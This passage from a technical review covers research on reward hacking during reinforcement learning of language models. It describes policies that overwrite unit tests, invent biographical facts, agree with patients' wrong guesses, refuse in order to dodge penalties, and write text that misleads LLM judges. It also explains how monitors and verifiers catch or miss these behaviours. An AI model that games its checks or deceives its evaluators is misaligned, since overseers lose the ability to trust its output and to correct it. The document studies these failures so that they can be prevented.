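| Marked features capped | 0.45 | 4.35 | 8.8% |
| Marked features penalized | 0.41 | 4.38 | 8.2% |

The refusals come from a separate test on over-cautious models. The length penalty closed 29% of the gap between proxy and reference reward, while penalizing the marked features closed 78%.

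Penalizing the features worked better than ignoring them, probably because these models had already learned to hack. Retraining included a KL penalty for moving away from the hacked model, so there was little pressure to drop a behavior that was merely no longer rewarded. Ignoring the features might work just as well for a policy that hasn't yet learned the hack. The method also requires examples of the hack, so it can't prevent one that nobody has seen.

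### Penalizing or discarding flagged rollouts

A more general approach is to run a detector on every rollout and act on whatever it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this most thoroughly in programming. Qwen3-4B earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3.0 for passing the tests, but a flaw in the setup let it replace the tests with its own. The detectors read whole responses because the model wrote no separate reasoning.

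The team compared a fixed penalty for flagged rollouts, a penalty that grew with the detector's score, and screening, which drops flagged rollouts before GRPO computes its advantages. The fixed penalty was normally 3.0, which cancels the reward for passing the tests.

A made-up group of eight rollouts shows how these treatments differ. One rollout is correct, five fail without hacking, and two are hacks. The detector catches one of the hacks.

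| Treatment | Correct | Honest failure | Missed hack | Caught hack | Both hacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.21 | −0.72 | +1.21 | +1.21 | +2.42 |
| Screening | +1.46 | −0.59 | +1.46 | 0 | +1.46 |
| Penalty of 3 | +1.62 | −0.54 | +1.62 | −0.54 | +1.08 |
| Penalty of 6 | +1.37 | −0.20 | +1.37 | −1.76 | −0.39 |

Screening only stops caught hacks from being reinforced. A penalty of 3 discourages them, but no more than it discourages honest failures. When the detector catches half the hacks, only the larger penalty makes hacking less likely overall.

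The same team ran an earlier version of the experiment in 2025, with three 200-step runs per setting. Without a detector, the trained policies hacked 79% of the time. A perfect detector cut this to about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with screening, and both policies solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. With imperfect detectors, screening prevented hacking less reliably than the penalty did, and four screening runs ended with hacking above 20%, compared with one penalty run. But screening did less damage to honest work, and at equal detector accuracy the screened policies solved 2.3 percentage points more problems.

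The 2026 study used ten runs per setting and 400 steps, and its results were worse. The policy learned to hack in every run without a detector and in most runs with a standard penalty, whether the detector was an LLM judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). The 2025 detectors probably worked better because they were specific to this exploit. The judge's instructions described it, and the probe had trained on examples of it. The 2026 judge had only a general description of reward hacking, and the main probe had trained on other kinds of deception. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from the same programming task, it again suppressed hacking.

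### How accurate the detector has to be

The rewards in the programming task imply a minimum penalty. Suppose the detector is right with probability $a$, its errors are random, and the policy solves a share $s$ of problems honestly. With a penalty of $L$, a hack earns $3.5 - aL$ on average, and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - (1-a)L$. The honest attempt earns more when

$$L > \frac{3(1-s)}{2a-1}$$

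| Detector accuracy | Unsolvable problem | 20% solved | 49% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | none works | none works | none works |

The policy initially solved about 20% of the standard training problems, so with a penalty of 3.0 and a 90% accurate detector, hacking and honest attempts earned about the same reward at the start. Wong and colleagues calculate that once the policy solves 35% of problems, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. But on any problem the policy never solved, hacking still earned more than an honest attempt. The team saw this happen in 2025, when one run with a simulated 90% accurate detector learned to hack.

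Easier problems helped for the same reason. When the policy initially solved 49% of the training problems, 60% of runs without a detector learned to hack, compared with all such runs on the standard set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later.

Real detectors did worse than this calculation suggests. Simulated detectors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones were equally or more accurate before training. Training can exploit only errors that follow a pattern, just as it can exploit a judge's bias but not its noise.

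Two of the LLM judges show that a test before training is a poor guide to how well a judge will work during training. Qwen3-235B classified 85.7% of sample responses correctly and GLM 5.1 classified 85.2%. Both caught about 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of other responses. But policies trained with GLM as the detector solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen solved 12.7%, barely more than the untrained model. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training.

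Penalties that were too small or too rare failed to stop hacking, but a larger penalty doesn't always work either. When the penalty was proportional to a probe's score and weighted at twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs broke down and produced almost no correct programs.

### Catching more hacks at the price of false alarms

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In the medical task, the policy earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Their first probe caught 18% of sample hacks and did not reduce hacking in training. Lowering its threshold raised the share of hacks it caught to 75% and its false-positive rate from 10% to 48%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 62% to 61%.

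Together with screening and easier questions, the more sensitive probe reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector. Accuracy on questions without a leading suggestion fell by 1.2 points. Screening can tolerate this many false alarms because it only removes a wrongly flagged response from the batch, whereas a penalty would train the policy to avoid that response. The team chose the threshold using labelled examples from the same task, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

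The other task was writing biographies, with sub-rewards for the number of claims, the share of those claims that Wikipedia supports, and overall quality. Doubling the weight on the number of claims made the policy invent facts.

| Training | Detail | Share of claims supported | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
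| Double weight, first judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved setup, which used a stronger judge with a lower threshold, almost completely stopped the policy from inventing facts. The policy still supported fewer of its claims than one trained with equal weights and no detector (0.32 against 0.49). When the designer knows which sub-reward causes the problem, correcting that sub-reward works better than using a detector to check the output.

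### When a constraint removes a hack and when it redirects it

When a constraint lowers the reward for one behaviour, training favours whichever other behaviour earns the most reward among those the policy sometimes produces. Reward hacking stops permanently only if that behaviour is doing the task as intended.

In the document-citation study, the reward was lower when boxes were too large, which left the policy with little choice but to draw a box around the evidence. Under the copy penalty on retrieved answers, refusing was easier than answering, and the policy refused most questions. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block the pattern the policy used most to exploit a judge, the policy soon found another.

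The padding example shows why a gate is less prone to this than a penalty. Suppose the policy can also recite a standard method that doesn't fit the problem, which always gives a wrong answer but gets a process score of 0.9. Reciting scores 0.27 under the weighted sum, still more than the honest attempt's 0.25. A penalty on padding would therefore move the policy from padding to reciting, while the gate gives both a reward of zero.

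A gate does not protect against hacks that fool the correctness check. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, every policy that replaced the tests would still have received a process reward gated on passing them. A gate is therefore most useful when the final check is hard to fool but the intermediate one is not.

Before training, designers can look for new hacks by scoring some refusals, empty answers and off-topic answers under the constrained reward. If any of these scores higher than an average honest attempt at a hard problem, the constraint will probably replace one hack with another.

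## Held-out, stronger and changing verifiers

Scoring refusals and empty answers before training can only catch hacks that developers have thought of. To find the others, they can use a held-out verifier, which scores the policy's work but never contributes to its reward.

### What makes a verifier held out

The most basic use of a held-out verifier is to show that reward and quality have diverged. Tiwari and colleagues needed only an answer key to show that accuracy stayed flat while the PRM's scores rose. Medical advice has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, used two judges. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded answers to new questions.

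Yang and colleagues checked whether Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores diverged during training. They ignored the size of the gap between the scores, since one judge may simply be stricter. A fixed difference in strictness shifts a whole curve up or down, but it can't make Claude's score fall while GPT-4o-mini's rises. In their science run, Claude's score dropped about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. They acknowledge that this test could mislead if Claude's errors changed as the policy changed.

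Developers can also use held-out scores to decide when to stop training or which of two methods worked better, but each such decision makes the verifier less independent. Scoring every 20 steps for 600 steps gives 30 checkpoints. If all 30 were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring checkpoint would on average score about 2 points too high. It may also be the checkpoint that benefits most from the verifier's bias.

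One such choice does little harm, because picking one of 30 checkpoints passes on at most $\log_2 30 \approx 5$ bits of information, far less than rewarding every rollout. But a developer who tries dozens of reward designs and keeps the one the judge scores highest is slowly optimizing against that judge. Using new questions for the final comparison would then remove the random error, but not the bias from selecting on that judge's scores, which would require a new verifier.

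A verifier that never gives a reward can still share the training judge's mistakes. Using a model from another developer removes errors peculiar to one model family but leaves those common to most language models. Giving the verifier different evidence can help more. A judge with an answer key or the cited page can catch errors that nobody could spot from the answer alone, and in the medical rubric study, judges without the rubric found a decline in quality that the panel using it had missed. Human labels don't depend on language models, but length and polish sway people too, and few projects can afford to have people grade every checkpoint.

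### Judges that reason before scoring

One way to strengthen a judge is to let it reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this makes a judge safer to train against. They used general instructions, many of them open-ended, and every judge read whole responses.

The reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these examples. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO to match its scores. Each judge then provided the only reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, while gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers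 to 1,000 new prompts.

Policies learned to hack non-reasoning judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their score from the reference judge rose and then fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the reference judge prevented it.

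With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. These policies were excellent by the study's own measure.

The researchers then read 100 answers from one of the policies, which had been trained from Llama-3.1-8B. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the response. The judge's instructions already included safeguards against such text, but these didn't prevent the problem, and neither did several rewrites of the instructions that targeted this pattern.

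The same answers also misled GPT-4.1. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, this small policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark.

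A judge's agreement with the reference on ordinary answers poorly predicted what happened in training. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference | Reference score revealed hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Yes |
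| 4B, reasoning imitated from reference | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from reference | 89.3 | No |

The amount of reasoning the judge wrote mattered too. The best 8B judge averaged 982 tokens of reasoning. Policies trained with versions that wrote about 200 or 43 tokens did worse on the reference score, and hacking was more severe with the shortest reasoning.

### What agreement between judges is worth

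Three judges approved of the Llama policy's answers: its training judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Their agreement is weak evidence of quality because the policy was trained to produce answers that a judge would approve. If three judges each accept 10% of bad answers and their errors are unrelated, all three accept only 0.1% of bad answers. But training makes a policy produce more of the answers that mislead its judge, and if the other judges have the same weakness, they will accept those answers too.

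These judges had a lot in common. The training judge had learned from the reference judge's scores and reasoning, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. When judges learned to reason without imitating the reference, the reference score revealed the hacking. Imitation may have copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so that exploits that worked on the training judge also worked on the reference. Liu and colleagues emphasize the benefits of access to the reference's reasoning, but their experiments can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer shouldn't evaluate a policy with the model used to train its judge.

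The study also shows that looking for diverging curves can miss reward hacking. Both scores rose together, and the researchers found the problem only by reading the answers. A sudden jump in a held-out score after hundreds of steps of slow improvement is therefore a good reason to read some answers.

Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed hacking. Reasoning judges did not prevent it either, and they led to hacking that was harder to detect. Each run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours and used 32 GPUs to host the judge, in addition to the 32 that trained the policy. Comparing pairs took roughly six times as long as scoring answers separately, because a group of 8 rollouts contains 28 pairs.

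### Ensembles that rise together

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tested whether several verifiers disagree once a policy starts exploiting them, as a developer might hope. The verifiers scored single actions, which are intermediate outputs. The policy played ALFWorld, a text game with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A process reward model (PRM) estimated how likely each action was to lead to success, based on 10,000 of the policy's own rollouts. After 400 steps of training against the PRM, the policy's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its process reward kept rising.

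The game's outcome shows whether the policy succeeded, but Choudhury wanted a warning of reward hacking that didn't depend on it. He trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose during training, so the ensemble gave no warning. The paper reports this result without figures.

The judge model from the introduction helps to explain it. Write the score from reward model $j$ as

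$$r_j = r_{\text{true}} + b + e_j$$

where $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_j$ is an error specific to one of them. Disagreement between the models reflects only $e_j$. Splitting the data makes $e_j$ vary, but if every part comes from the same early policy, none of the models learns about the unfamiliar actions a later policy will try. The shared error $b$ can then grow while the models continue to agree. Models trained on data from different policies might disagree more usefully, but the experiment did not test this.

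Retraining the PRM on rollouts from the updated policy did help, raising the success rate on new games from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three rounds. Success levelled off within each round, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the PRM outside the PRM's training data. Retraining therefore delayed the damage but did not prevent exploitation. Each round needed 10,000 new rollouts but no LLM judge, because the game determined success.

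### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

A verifier can also change without retraining. Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always leaving at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all rollouts in a group on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

In the ankle example, removing the criterion about recovery time gives the X-ray-only answer 0.73 and the first-aid-only answer 0.62. Removing the criterion about getting an X-ray gives them 0.47 and 1.00, so on that step training favours the more dangerous answer. Such swings average out over many steps. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of removal, dropout multiplies every answer's expected lead over its group by the same factor, $1-f$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It also adds noise with variance

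$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's mark on it minus the group's average mark.

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 1 point, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion therefore varies more than the reward for broad quality. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism. Its limit is that a habit that earns undeserved credit on many criteria at once would also get a steady reward.

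The table shows Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B. "Undeserved" is the average share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected late in training.

| Field | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Average, steps 400–600 | Undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

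This is evidence that dropout delays the decline in score. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. The advantage lasted through two full passes over the training data. Smaller models mostly benefited too, but dropping half the criteria gave the 1.7B model no gain in medicine. For the 8B model in medicine, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Almost every setting was run only once.

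Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria test for the same thing, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes all three only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together. It raised Claude's late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both fields and three model sizes.

Dropout needs no extra judge calls, because GPT-4o-mini marks the whole rubric in one call anyway. Measuring its effect is more expensive, because scoring 1,000 medical answers 30 times takes 30,000 calls to Claude, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. But those calls may help more than dropout does, because they can show when to stop training. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have kept a score of about 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout,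 though picking the best of 30 checkpoints slightly inflates that figure.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

The search agent DR Tulu trained on rubrics that gained new criteria as the policy changed. For each question, Shao and colleagues started with criteria based on search results, which stayed in use throughout. The rest changed at every step:

1. The policy writes several reports.
2. GPT-4.1 reads them, along with what the policy found and the existing rubric, and writes criteria that separate good reports from bad ones. Some reward strengths and others penalize faults, such as copying sources word for word.
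3. GPT-4.1-mini marks each report on each criterion.
4. The method deletes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of scores.

To show how a changing rubric could stop an unforeseen behavior, the team trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (answering questions with the help of retrieved documents). The initial rubric's only criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which the fixed rubric did nothing to discourage. When the rubric could change, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria against the code, and it became less common.

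This one small example shows that the method can detect and reduce a conspicuous fault. In the full training runs, removing the new criteria lowered average benchmark scores by up to 2 points, and the difference grew over time. But the team did not measure how often the policy earned undeserved credit, so these results don't show whether the new criteria prevented hacking or simply helped the policy learn more. The models with the highest training reward were not always the best on benchmarks, and the team warns that a policy could still learn the training judge's preferences.

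The rule for deleting criteria limits which hacks the method can stop. If every report in a group contains the same fault, a criterion against that fault gives them all the same score, so the rule deletes it. Keeping the criterion wouldn't help, because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. The method therefore has to catch a hack before it spreads to every report in a group.

Favouring criteria on which scores vary widely may also lower performance. Yang and colleagues tested a related method, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. Its late score in medicine was 27.0, compared with 28.2 without any change, perhaps because answers differ most on the criteria that a policy is learning to game. They ran a simplified version of POW3R only once, and DR Tulu also adds new criteria, so the comparison is only suggestive.

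Changing the rubric takes an extra call to GPT-4.1 for every question at every step. Marking each criterion separately adds even more calls. With 8 reports and 10 criteria, it takes 80 judge calls, compared with 8 for marking the whole rubric at once. Cheaper models did nearly as well. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score had risen from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 59.6 with the GPT models, and to 58.3 when Qwen3-8B wrote the criteria and judged the reports.

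### Training the verifier alongside the policy

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the verifier at every training step. The verifier is a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads a maths question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and scores only whether the final answer is correct. Their method also relies on a rule-based checker. On a test set, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers.

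At each step, the policy first trains on the reward model's scores. For each question, the method then picks a response that the rule accepts and has an assistant model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. If the rule confirms that the new answer is wrong, the reward model trains on the pair with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{right}) - R(\text{wrong})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the right response's score rises above the wrong one's.

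The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 54.9% and 38.9% for the Qwen starting model and fixed reward model, but its individual scores average to the figures shown here.)

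With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120 as its reward approached the maximum of 1. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The reward model's own accuracy on a standard test stayed close to 89.7% after the updates.

This is evidence of prevention, but only within a short run. The stated settings imply about 195 steps in total, so the experiment can't rule out a later collapse. It's unclear why the method works. Hong and colleagues argue that the updates close loopholes as the policy finds them, but the wrong answers in those updates are made by rewriting correct solutions, not taken from the policy's own exploits. The method also skips the update for a question when the rule accepts none of the responses, so the reward model gets no correction on the hardest questions, where the policy tends to gain the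 most from exploits.

The method needs no calls to a large judge, but it requires a reliable rule, separate training for the reward model, and at least one rewrite per question by the assistant model. It gained only about half a point over using that rule alone, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the damage done by the fixed reward model.

### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so a verifier has to find the faults in the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to list a proof's faults and give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs. The verifier's reward was

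$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the expert's.

This reward also had a loophole, because nothing checked the verifier's list of faults, an intermediate output. If a proof deserved 0.5 because it omitted a case, the verifier could invent an unrelated fault, give a score of 0.5 and earn full reward.

The team added a second verifier, called a meta-verifier. Experts scored a set of the first verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned from these to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the proof's score. The team then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a report with only invented faults should earn nothing, even if its score for the proof is right.

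The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed just as accurate. However, the meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so it was no longer held out. The proofs were new, but part of the gain may have come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly, rather than from better reports.

The same idea lets the system label new proofs automatically. The first verifier examines each proof $n$ times. The meta-verifier then checks each report of a fault $m$ times and accepts the report if a majority of the checks confirm it. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are accepted, the proof gets that score. If no report of a fault is accepted, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset.

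The second level makes repeated checking useful. Suppose one check has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle error. Eight independent checks will all miss it $0.7^8 \approx 6\%$ of the time. But if each check also has a 20% chance of wrongly reporting a fault in a sound proof, eight checks will produce at least one false alarm $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$ of the time, so the second level has to filter the reports. With $m = 4$, a proof takes 8 calls if no check reports a fault and $8 + 8 \times 4 = 40$ if every check does.

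In practice, repeated checks by one model aren't independent. If the verifier misses the same kind of gap every time, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next round of training trains the verifier to accept such gaps. The policy that writes the proofs starts from the verifier's own parameters, so it may well miss the same gaps. The team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but gives no figures.

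The policy also had to assess its own proof, and this assessment accounted for 24% of its reward. When a proof is worthless, the policy receives 0.24 if it accurately describes the proof's faults and nothing if it rates the proof perfect. This gives the policy an incentive to report failure, which many of the rewards in earlier sections did not provide.

Experts graded the final system's best proofs and accepted complete solutions to 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Every proof they accepted as complete had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. This much checking takes a lot of compute, since the search starts with 64 proofs per problem and checks each one 64 times, which is 4,096 verifier calls per problem before any revision. The expert grades are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed,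 because the paper reports no policy trained without it.
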